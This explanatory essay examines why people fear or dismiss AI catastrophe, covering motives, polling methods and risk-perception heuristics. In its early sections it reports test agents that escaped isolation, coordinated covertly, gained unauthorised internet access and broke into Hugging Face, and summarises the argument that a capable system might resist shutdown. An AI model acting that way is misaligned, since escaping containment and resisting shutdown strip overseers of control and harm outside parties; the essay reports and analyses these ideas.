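# Why people believe or doubt that AI will end in catastrophe: motives, status, media and the accuracy of public risk perception

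## The dispute over why people fear AI catastrophe

Some people who study and build artificial intelligence (AI) think it could end humanity, while other specialists dismiss the idea. They disagree about the technology and about why people fear it or don't. Critics attribute the fear to money, vanity or watching too many films, and the people they criticise explain the absence of fear in much the same way.

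The dispute intensified in 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of acting irresponsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026).

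### What the warners expect

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse from which humanity could not recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. A *doom belief* is the belief that AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The phrase sounds mocking, but it is used here without judging whether the belief is true. *Warners* are the researchers, executives and campaigners who argue in public that AI may cause such a catastrophe.

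Their reasoning starts with what AI can do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes university scientists and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. If such systems take over most AI research, each generation could help build a better one faster, and years of progress might shrink to months. This loop could slow because new ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing hardware, and training a large model can take three months or more however good the researchers are. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but they think the loop could produce systems that outdo human experts in most fields.

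Few people would fear a highly capable AI system that did exactly what its developers wanted, but developers cannot yet guarantee that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, gives a simple example. Developers may train a model to predict the next word of a text when they want a product that gives accurate and helpful answers, and the two aims only partly coincide. This mismatch may lead a chatbot to give a wrong answer, but people who warn of catastrophe fear it could lead a system more capable than its overseers to pursue a goal that nobody chose and resist any shutdown that would get in the way. They have long argued that such a system would need no malice to kill people, and Singal relays this argument to lay readers in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*.

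Both sides cite an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was running cyber-security tests on roughly 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues consider this a small example of what more capable systems might do, which at the extreme could include causing human extinction, though they add that AI might also speed up safety research. Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, saw the same events as "engineering problems to be solved", NDTV Profit reports. He argued that aeroplanes became safe because engineers kept finding and fixing faults.

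That difference in outlook is common among specialists. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent.

People in and around the industry often state their position as a *p(doom)*, the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. These numbers vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists a figure below 0.01 per cent for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent, according to the blog post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Two such numbers may also refer to different events. Hubinger's number covers the death of all humans within ten years. In March 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5 per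 cent for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes, with AI contributing about 3 of those 5 percentage points. Some people also count a permanent loss of human power to machines as doom, even if everybody survives.

### Explaining the fear, and explaining its absence

Critics offer three explanations for why people believe AI will end in catastrophe. The first is self-interest, in that people believe what suits them, and an alarming claim about a product can make it look powerful. The second is status, in that people are drawn to beliefs that set them apart, such as knowledge of a danger that others have missed. The third is the media, in that people believe what they see there, and films and headlines have shown them murderous machines for decades.

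All three accusations circulated in autumn 2026, often mixed together. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can double as advertising. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* links the commercial motive to a long history of stories about intelligent machines. But the accusations differ in what they imply about sincerity. An executive who exaggerates a danger to impress investors need not believe in it, while a researcher who finds the danger gripping because it makes her own work matter more may be completely sincere.

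People who warn of catastrophe explain the doubters in a similar way. They say that people who build AI, own shares in it or simply enjoy working on it have reasons to think it safe, because that belief serves their interests and comforts them. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in inventing deep learning, the technique behind current AI, gives the most detailed account, and it is about himself. For years he was untroubled by talk of catastrophe. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a book-length case for the danger in 2019 and following the argument while "looking the other way" when it came to his own career. He writes that it hurts to think one's life's work may be destructive, so people take comfort in reassuring arguments. The forum page *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks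 from AGI* makes the blunter claim that people believe what sounds good to believe.

Bengio's account is vivid, but he wrote it after he had changed his mind, and people who change their minds tend to remember their old opinions as blindness. He grants that biases probably still affect his thinking. His case also counts against the simplest form of the critics' charge, that warners believe what suits them, because believing in doom does not obviously suit him. He writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would like someone to convince him that there is no need to worry. Anyone who makes this charge has to name the benefit of the belief and show that it outweighs the discomfort.

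### Whose belief is in question

The explanations apply to three groups. The general public mostly encounters the subject casually, through news, films and conversation. People who warn of catastrophe have usually spent years on the arguments and tied their reputations to them. Specialists who dismiss the warning, such as Ng, have worked on the technology themselves. An influence that is strong in one group may be weak or absent in another, so evidence about one group cannot be assumed to apply to the others.

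In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that the public's taste for apocalyptic fiction does little to explain why climate scientists expect catastrophe. Sceptics infer that expert forecasts of disaster come from the same taste that draws audiences to stories about zombie outbreaks, nuclear wars and alien invasions, but their evidence is only about audiences. Climate scientists submit their work to hostile scrutiny, are anxious about the future and in some cases decide not to have children, none of which suggests entertainment. Levy does not extend this verdict to AI, where he thinks it is probably too soon to judge whether the experts are true believers responding to good evidence. But his objection to the inference still applies, because a critic who attributes an expert's fear of AI to films needs evidence that films influenced that expert.

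*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* argues that researchers with no company post, and employees who resigned and gave up valuable shares, are as concerned as the executives. This is a good reply to critics who call the warnings salesmanship, because a commercial motive can apply only to people who stand to gain commercially. It does not show that academics have no other motive, since they too can gain attention from a frightening claim.

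People who warn of AI catastrophe can make similar mistakes, such as concluding from Field's survey that doubters in general are ignorant. The survey found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts, but it covered only experts. Even among them, their lack of concern may explain their unfamiliarity, because an expert who thinks a subject has no substance has little reason to learn its vocabulary.

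### Four things that pass for belief

Asking whether someone "believes in AI doom" may mean asking about any of four things: how likely they think a catastrophe is (*probability*), whether they feel dread or lose sleep over it (*worry*), how much effort they think society should put into preventing it (*priority*), or what they say or sign in public (*public statement*).

Ruth, a hypothetical woman who draws up timetables for a regional railway, tells a pollster that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 5 per cent. She feels almost nothing about it and loses sleep over her mother's health instead. She still thinks governments should spend far more on prevention, because she would never let a train leave with a one-in-twenty chance of derailing. When a colleague at lunch calls the subject science fiction, she laughs along so as not to seem odd. A researcher who measured worry would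 class Ruth as unconcerned, one who measured priorities would class her as alarmed, and her colleagues take her for a sceptic.

Real people also show this gap between understanding the danger and feeling it. Bengio followed the argument for danger well before he felt anything about it. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* describes a similar delay in others, who first respond with ridicule and denial and become afraid only after long thought. This is the campaign group's impression, not a measurement.

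People who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely may also treat it as a priority because the size of the loss matters as well as its likelihood. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone may safely ignore it. He uses commercial aviation as a benchmark. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in 10 million per flight, which Price treats as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from an AI that threatens the species. Someone with a p(doom) of 0.1 per cent does not expect a catastrophe, but by this standard the risk is still ten thousand times too high. One objection is that such a rule would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a large enough disaster. Price accepts this in general but replies that the probabilities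 people claim for AI are far from tiny.

People can agree on a probability and still have opposite priorities. In 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard discussed whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. By Szilard's account, which Bengio quotes, Fermi put the chance at about 10 per cent and thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, whereas Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions. The best-known public warning about AI, a single sentence signed by hundreds of experts in May 2023, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability, so a person could sign it with a p(doom) of 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

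Some researchers build these distinctions into their questionnaires. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) treat how bad, how likely and how important extinction is as three separate questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk, has separate measures for the probability of catastrophe, people's confidence in their answer, and global priority.

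Some people's actions fit badly with what they say about the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned probabilities of catastrophe of about 10 to 25 per cent while their companies carried on building AI (by autumn 2026 Anthropic's chiefs were calling for a slowdown). A critic may read this as proof that they do not mean what they say. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two prominent people who warn of catastrophe, considers another reading, in which each builder assumes that somebody else will build it anyway. The companies' conduct alone does not show which reading is right.

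What members of the public say can be even further from what they believe. Levy cites a May 2012 Ipsos poll in which 8 per cent of respondents worldwide said the apocalypse would come that December, when the Mayan calendar resets. Few people seem to have said goodbye to their families or taken out loans they never expected to repay, and Levy concludes that most of the 8 per cent did not really believe it. This inference is reasonable, though he has no data on what those respondents did.

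All this limits how much each causal explanation can account for. Profit may explain why an executive makes a public statement about AI risk, but not what probability of catastrophe he would give in private. A frightening film could make someone worry more for a week without changing how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### What caused a belief, and whether it is true

People's motives for fearing or doubting an AI catastrophe don't show whether AI is dangerous. Proof that everyone who warns of catastrophe wants attention, or that every doubter owns shares in an AI company, would not make AI systems any more or less dangerous. Judging the danger requires examining the systems.

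Several participants in the dispute sometimes acknowledge this. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng lists the incentives for alarm, then concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments on the substance matter most. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answers Pinker's four arguments against superintelligence before complaining about his conduct.

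Motives still matter because most people cannot check the technical arguments themselves and have to decide whom to trust. Price objects to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* for impugning the motives of people who warn about AI, but allows for attacks on a messenger's character where they bear on the credibility of the advice. If an adviser profits from the advice, readers have reason to trust it less, but the profit is not direct evidence about the danger. In what philosophers call a *debunking argument*, someone argues that a belief is unjustified because its cause has no connection with its truth. Philosophers disagree about when such arguments work.

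## What surveys show the public believes

Polls differ widely on whether the public is afraid of AI, although critics who blame films and headlines for that fear assume it exists. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, three organisations asked American adults about human extinction caused by AI, and the share who seemed to expect or fear it ranged from 4 to 46 per cent.

The highest figure comes from the polling company YouGov, which asked 1,000 adults how concerned they were about nine possible causes of extinction. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that counts extinction risks among the world's most pressing problems, reports the result in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 adults the same month. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tracks and wants to increase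 public awareness of the danger, surveyed 300.

| What Americans said in April 2023 | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat or very concerned that AI might end the human race | 46% | YouGov, in 80,000 Hours |
| AI somewhat or very likely to cause extinction, no time limit | 44% | YouGov, in Rethink Priorities |
| AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
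| Listed AI, unprompted, among three possible causes of extinction | 12% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| Picked AI from a list as the single most likely cause | 4% | Rethink Priorities |

All six figures can be right. Someone may be concerned about AI because extinction would be terrible, but think extinction improbable in the next fifty years and fear nuclear war more. That person would be counted in the 46 per cent and in no other row. The figures all come from the same month and country, so most of the spread must come from differences in the questions. They are more than three years old, so they are weak evidence of opinion in autumn 2026.

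### What "concerned" means

Rethink Priorities objected that YouGov's word "concerned" could refer to probability, to worry or to how bad extinction would be, so it asked about worry separately. In response, 72 per cent said they worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and fewer than 10 per cent worried a lot. Worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting it to kill everyone, so those who worried were not necessarily thinking of extinction.

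In June 2023 Rethink Priorities polled another 2,407 American adults and showed them the statement experts had issued the month before, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority". About 59 per cent agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. In the same poll, 68 per cent worried about AI "only a little bit" or less. A newspaper could have used these results to report either that most Americans consider reducing this risk a global priority or that most are not worried about AI.

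People also answer differently when the question sets a time limit. YouGov set none, so its respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. The answer scales differed too ("somewhat likely" is not quite "moderately likely"), so the fall from 44 to 22 per cent cannot all be attributed to the fifty-year limit.

The way a poll describes AI can affect the answers. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that 9 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, a Rethink Priorities poll found 48 per cent. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves" may have made people think of hostile machines, but says it does not know what caused the difference.

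### Naming AI without a prompt

A list of dangers suggests answers to respondents, so the Existential Risk Observatory instead asks people to write down three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. It counts respondents as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they mention only "technology". The share counted as aware rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in the latest round, in 2026.

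These figures are the most recent evidence on public opinion in this section, but they are rough. With 300 respondents, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way at the upper end of the series. The rise from 12 to 15 per cent may therefore be chance, while the rise from 24 to 34 is probably real. The respondents come from Prolific, a paid-survey website, and may well hear more about AI than most people do. The Observatory says that some of them don't take the questions seriously and that the 34 per cent means little on its own. It puts more trust in the trend, which it tentatively attributes to faster progress in AI and to what it calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, with the media attention that followed. That is a reasonable guess, but the published figures do not show what respondents had read or watched.

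Naming a danger is also only weak evidence that a respondent expects it to happen, since someone who writes "nuclear war, a pandemic, AI" may consider all three extremely unlikely.

Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults much the same open question in the summer of 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population. About 9 per cent named AI, far fewer than named climate change (58 per cent), nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction (42 per cent) or pandemics (37 per cent). A year earlier, YouGov had let Britons pick up to three causes from a list, and 17 per cent picked AI.

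YouGov's list should have produced lower figures than Rethink Priorities' blank spaces, because YouGov's respondents ticked about two causes on average, while nearly everybody in the other survey wrote down three. Climate change did score lower on the list, at 38 per cent. Nuclear war scored higher, at 55 per cent, perhaps because many people facing a blank space wrote only "war", which Rethink Priorities counted separately. AI also scored higher on the list, which is harder to explain. Either the idea had not occurred to people until they saw it and then found it plausible, or they had thought of it but left it out for fear of looking silly.

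There is a little evidence on whether people are embarrassed to admit they think AI extinction is likely. In an April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to guess what percentage of their fellow citizens thought it at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18 per cent and the median 13, while 9 per cent said they thought so themselves. People who hide an opinion may still attribute it to others, so the gap could mean that some respondents hid their views. It could equally mean that people are bad at guessing what others think.

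### Probabilities in per cent

People's percentage estimates of the risk vary widely, even though they look more exact than answers such as "somewhat likely". In June 2023, a Rethink Priorities poll asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26 per cent, the median was 15 per cent, and the most common answer was about 1 per cent. An estimated 13 per cent of adults would say exactly zero.

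Suppose ten respondents put the chance of extinction at 0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 25, 50, 70 and 80 per cent. Their mean is 26 per cent, their median is 15 and their most common answer is 1. The three highest answers contribute 200 of the 260 points in the total, so "the average American sees a 26 per cent chance of extinction" would describe almost nobody in the group. The median is less affected by extreme answers, but it also doesn't show that four of the ten answered 3 per cent or less.

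Some answers of "50 per cent" may not be probability estimates. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in the 1990s that people often say "50 per cent" when they mean they have no idea, much as they say "fifty-fifty" in conversation. If 10 per cent of respondents did this, their answers would contribute five percentage points to the mean without expressing any view about AI.

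Answers given as percentages also fit poorly with answers given in words. Two months before the June poll, 66 per cent of Americans had told Rethink Priorities that AI extinction within ten years was "not at all likely". The June poll covered a longer period, the 77 years to 2100, which explains part of the difference. But someone who thinks the idea far-fetched can easily tick "not at all likely", whereas a question that requires a percentage makes them choose a figure. Rethink Priorities cautions that respondents may not understand what the different percentages imply.

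### The same people asked in percentages and in odds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict, ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) spent four months estimating and debating threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament. For comparison, the Institute put similar questions to 912 college graduates. Ezra Karger, who led the work, discusses the graduates' answers in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

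When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median chance of 5 per cent that humanity would be extinct by 2100, and of 2 per cent that AI would be the cause. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the specialists.

The Institute then went back to the same people and asked again in a different format. It first showed them the odds of some familiar events, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then it asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

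The estimate for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000, from 2 per cent (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million, though the respondents had heard no new argument about AI between the two answers. With about 8 billion people alive, a 2 per cent chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 160 million lives, more than the population of Russia, while a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to fewer than 270. A government would rebuild its budget around the risk if it took the first estimate seriously, but would probably do nothing if it believed the second.

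Karger thinks that people who state a low probability often cannot tell 2 per cent from 1 in 300,000. People get little practice judging such rare events in daily life, and experience doesn't correct their mistakes. If an event with a one-in-a-billion chance fails to happen, someone who said 1 per cent looks as good as someone who said one in a million. Asking for a percentage probably makes this worse, since few people think of writing 0.0001. People may write "one or two per cent" just to mean "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told interviewers that she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction and then put the chance at about 15 per cent.

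The figure of 1 in 30 million should not be taken as the public's actual belief, because it depended on the examples the researchers showed. When the Institute removed the smallest odds from its list of examples and asked again, several people just chose the smallest that remained. They meant "as unlikely as anything you have shown me". The test also changed the form of the answer and the examples beside it at the same time, so it cannot show which had the larger effect.

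Examples of known odds can improve an estimate as well as distort it. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed below one in a million, then raised her guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. This was only one person's guess, but it shows that comparisons don't always lower estimates. Her guess could be checked against death records, which don't exist for AI extinction.

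It is unknown whether specialists would shift in the same way, since the Institute had not tried the test on them when Karger gave the interview. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected a smaller one among the tournament's participants, because most of the specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect smaller than a factor of 600,000 could still be very large.

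### How likely extinction would have to be

Coleman and his co-authors went on to ask what people would want done about a given risk. Their paper *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026) reports five studies of extinction from any cause, not just AI. The data are older than the publication date suggests.

| Study | Date | Sample | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
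| 1a | July 2022 | 185 Americans | Survey of badness, likelihood and priority |
| 1b | February 2023 | 143 Chinese | Survey with the same core questions |
| 2 | March 2024 | 251 Americans | Survey that ranked extinction against other issues |
| 3 | January 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Experiment on how people see the size of the loss |
| 4 | March 2023 | 568 Americans | Experiment on teaching people to weigh risks |

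About two-thirds of the American respondents and 70 per cent of the Chinese respondents said that extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. Between 6 and 10 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. In Study 1a, 92 per cent of the Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

The median American put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5 per cent in both 2022 and 2024. The median Chinese respondent said 15 per cent for this century, though in samples this small the difference could be due to chance. *Public opinion about existential risk*, an online survey of 395 Americans, also found 5 per cent for the next 100 years, with 1 per cent for the next 50 and 20 per cent for the next 500. The 5 per cent answer is clearly repeatable, but the Forecasting Research Institute's graduates also gave it before they switched to 1 in 15 million, so repeating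 the question in percentages cannot show that people hold the belief firmly.

Coleman and colleagues then asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should become the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. Of the respondents, 71 per cent of the Americans and 64 per cent of the Chinese gave a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk, so by their own standard preventing extinction should not be the highest priority.

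Yet 63 per cent of the same Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction "should be the very highest priority". Since 71 per cent said extinction was not likely enough to come first, at least a third must have given both answers. People seem to agree easily that an issue should come first when the statement mentions no other issues. In Study 2, Americans ranked eight issues, and reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

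The two experiments tested whether people could be persuaded to rank extinction higher. In Study 3, half of the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. All participants then answered the same question about a risk to the whole human population. The researchers expected the city question to make people more aware of how much more was at stake in extinction. As expected, the median threshold for extinction was lower with the city question, at 9.5 per cent compared with 20 per cent without it. But when participants divided limited resources between extinction and five everyday issues, on a scale from −3 (everyday issue) to +3 (extinction), the averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

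Study 4 gave half of the participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in *expected value*, the rule of multiplying the probability of an outcome by how much is at stake. They practised on cases such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands, and 85 per cent got at least two of three exercises right. They were then asked to apply the rule to extinction. The training barely changed their threshold (20 per cent, against 22 in the untrained group) or their priorities (−0.69 against −0.68), but their median estimate of the risk dropped from 12 per cent to 5 per cent. The training therefore increased the share of people who thought extinction too unlikely to come first, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Perhaps practising with small probabilities made people more cautious about giving high estimates.

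Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed and don't follow from their beliefs about probability and loss. They also allow that people may already have reasoned roughly this way, or may have failed to apply the lesson about volcanoes to extinction. There is another possible sign in the figures that wording matters. The untrained group in Study 4 averaged −0.68 and the comparison group in Study 3 averaged +0.54, a difference of 1.2 points between two American samples from the same website two months apart. Neither experiment shifted answers by nearly that much. Everyone in Study 3 had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone in the world if it happened, which may have tilted their answers towards extinction.

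An earlier set of studies helps to explain why the public does not rank extinction first. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second, because extinction destroys the whole future as well as the people alive. Among participants who ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and extinction as the worst, only 23 per cent in Britain and 19 per cent in the United States agreed with him.

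The shares rose to 50 and 39 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 and 67 per cent when the text promised survivors a long and extremely happy future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally concentrate on the immediate deaths. People who warn of AI catastrophe, by contrast, often treat the loss of the future as the main reason to consider extinction worse than other disasters. Someone who tells a pollster that extinction would be terrible may be thinking of billions of deaths, and might say nearly the same of a catastrophe from which humanity could recover.

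### What worries AI researchers most

Even experts' answers depend on the question. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent).

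Karanam answers the question in her title with "Our survey suggests not". The survey shows that few researchers put extinction first, which is good evidence that the profession is not obsessed with doom, but it does not show that they consider extinction impossible or even very unlikely. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, and is certain that it is already spreading false news, could reasonably answer "misinformation". When another survey asked AI researchers for a probability, the median was around 5 to 10 per cent, according to Rethink Priorities.

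The share of answers about catastrophe also depends on how the answers were sorted. Another 4.0 per cent concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will follow human values and stay under human direction. Some of those researchers may have been thinking of catastrophe and others of everyday failures. Counting all their answers as being about catastrophe would roughly double the share, but it would still be small.

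### How common doom belief is

None of the polls described here reliably shows what percentage of the public believes in AI doom. Believing in doom means thinking there is a "substantial" chance of catastrophe, and respondents' estimates are too unstable to show how many people think so. Judging by answers given as percentages, about half of American adults held a doom belief in June 2023 if 15 per cent counts as substantial. But in the odds test, at least half of a sample of graduates put the chance at 1 in 30 million or less. Most likely, many people had never settled on a number and made one up to fit the answer format.

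Comparisons within a single survey are safer, because respondents are asked about every danger in the same words. In the American and British polls of 2023 and 2024, far fewer people feared extinction from AI than from nuclear war or climate change. Comparisons over time are also fairly safe when the question stays the same. Far more Americans now mention AI when asked an open-ended question about extinction than in 2022, but their answers don't show whether they also consider extinction from AI more likely.

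Surveys of special audiences should not be counted as evidence of public opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that after a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the median estimate among 89 attendees was 70 per cent. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. The question covered severe loss of human power as well as extinction, and assumed that AI development would go ahead unimpeded.

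Changing the answer format shifted people's estimates by a factor of hundreds of thousands. A rise of a few percentage points after a film or news story is therefore weak evidence that the film or story caused it, unless the researchers asked everyone the same question in the same format and included a comparison group that saw something else.

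## How people judge dangers they have never experienced

People asked about the risk of human extinction have to judge something that has never happened. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so people rely on mental shortcuts, which psychologists call *heuristics*. These work well enough in daily life but go wrong in fairly predictable ways. They can mislead even someone who has no stake in the answer and is trying hard to get it right. This differs from *motivated reasoning*, in which the conclusion a person wants steers their thinking.

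### What comes easily to mind

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. They called this the *availability heuristic*. In one experiment they played people a list of 39 names, 19 belonging to famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down all the names they could remember, and on average they recalled about 12 of the 19 famous names and 8 of the 20 others. The listeners who misjudged the list had nothing to gain from the mistake. They thought there were more famous names because those names were easier to recall.

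The availability heuristic predicts that people will think an AI catastrophe more likely once they can picture one. The Existential Risk Observatory's open question measures almost directly what comes to mind, so the rise in answers that mention AI is good evidence that the idea now comes to mind more easily. The question doesn't test whether this makes people think a catastrophe more likely.

Availability may also explain why familiar harms worry people more than unfamiliar ones. In three experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), over 10,000 Americans and Britons were more concerned about job losses and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Most people can think of someone who lost a job, which may make that harm easier to imagine. But job losses are also more likely than extinction, so people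 might give the same answer without relying on availability.

### Judging by how it feels

According to the *affect heuristic*, people also use their good or bad feelings about a technology to judge both its risks and its benefits. The idea came from surveys in which people tended to see less benefit in technologies they considered riskier. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this pattern as consistent across fields from gene technology to nuclear energy. The pattern is odd, since real risks and benefits should often go together. Few people would put up with a dangerous technology that was also useless.

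Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and two colleagues tested the explanation in 2000. They gave people short texts about technologies such as nuclear power, some describing only the benefits and others only the risks. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their rating of the risk, though the text didn't mention risk. In another experiment, the researchers made people answer quickly, which left less time for analysis, and the inverse relationship between their ratings of risk and benefit grew stronger.

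The evidence on AI shows the pattern but does not establish its cause. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 Germans, each of whom rated 15 out of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade. The statements ranged from AI raising living standards to AI seeing humans as a threat. Respondents rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. Perceived risk and usefulness together accounted for 96.4 per cent of the variation in how positively people rated the statements, and usefulness was the stronger predictor. Perceived likelihood made no significant difference.

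A figure as high as 96.4 per cent suggests that the scales for "risky", "useful" and "positive" were partly measuring the same thing. The affect heuristic predicts this, but it could also happen because people who answer several similar scales in a row try to be consistent. Gabbiadini and colleagues (2024) also found that people who see more social risk in AI tend to see less social value in it, but their preliminary study was correlational too. An experiment like the one on nuclear power would be stronger evidence. If the heuristic does apply, someone who enjoys using a chatbot should rate the danger of extinction lower for that reason alone, and someone angry about AI-generated art should rate it higher.

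### Dread and the unknown

Some dangers frighten people far more than others that kill just as many. To find out why, Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and three colleagues asked people in 1978 to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists the characteristics, which include whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether science understands it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of these ratings rose and fell together. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds such patterns, to reduce the ratings to a few underlying factors.

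Two of these factors became the standard way to map risk perception. In *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, *dread* covers dangers that seem uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal, potentially catastrophic and threatening to future generations, while *unknown* risk covers dangers that are unfamiliar, cannot be observed and cause harm after a delay. In Slovic's 1987 summary, nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both factors and bicycles scored low on both.

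Extinction caused by AI fits nearly every item in both descriptions. It would kill everyone, nobody would have agreed to it, and the people who warn of it say it could not be stopped once it began. It would also be new and, until late in the process, perhaps invisible. An AI system that drafts emails belongs elsewhere on the map, since people choose to use it and it kills nobody. Respondents to a survey question about "AI" have to decide which of the two they are rating.

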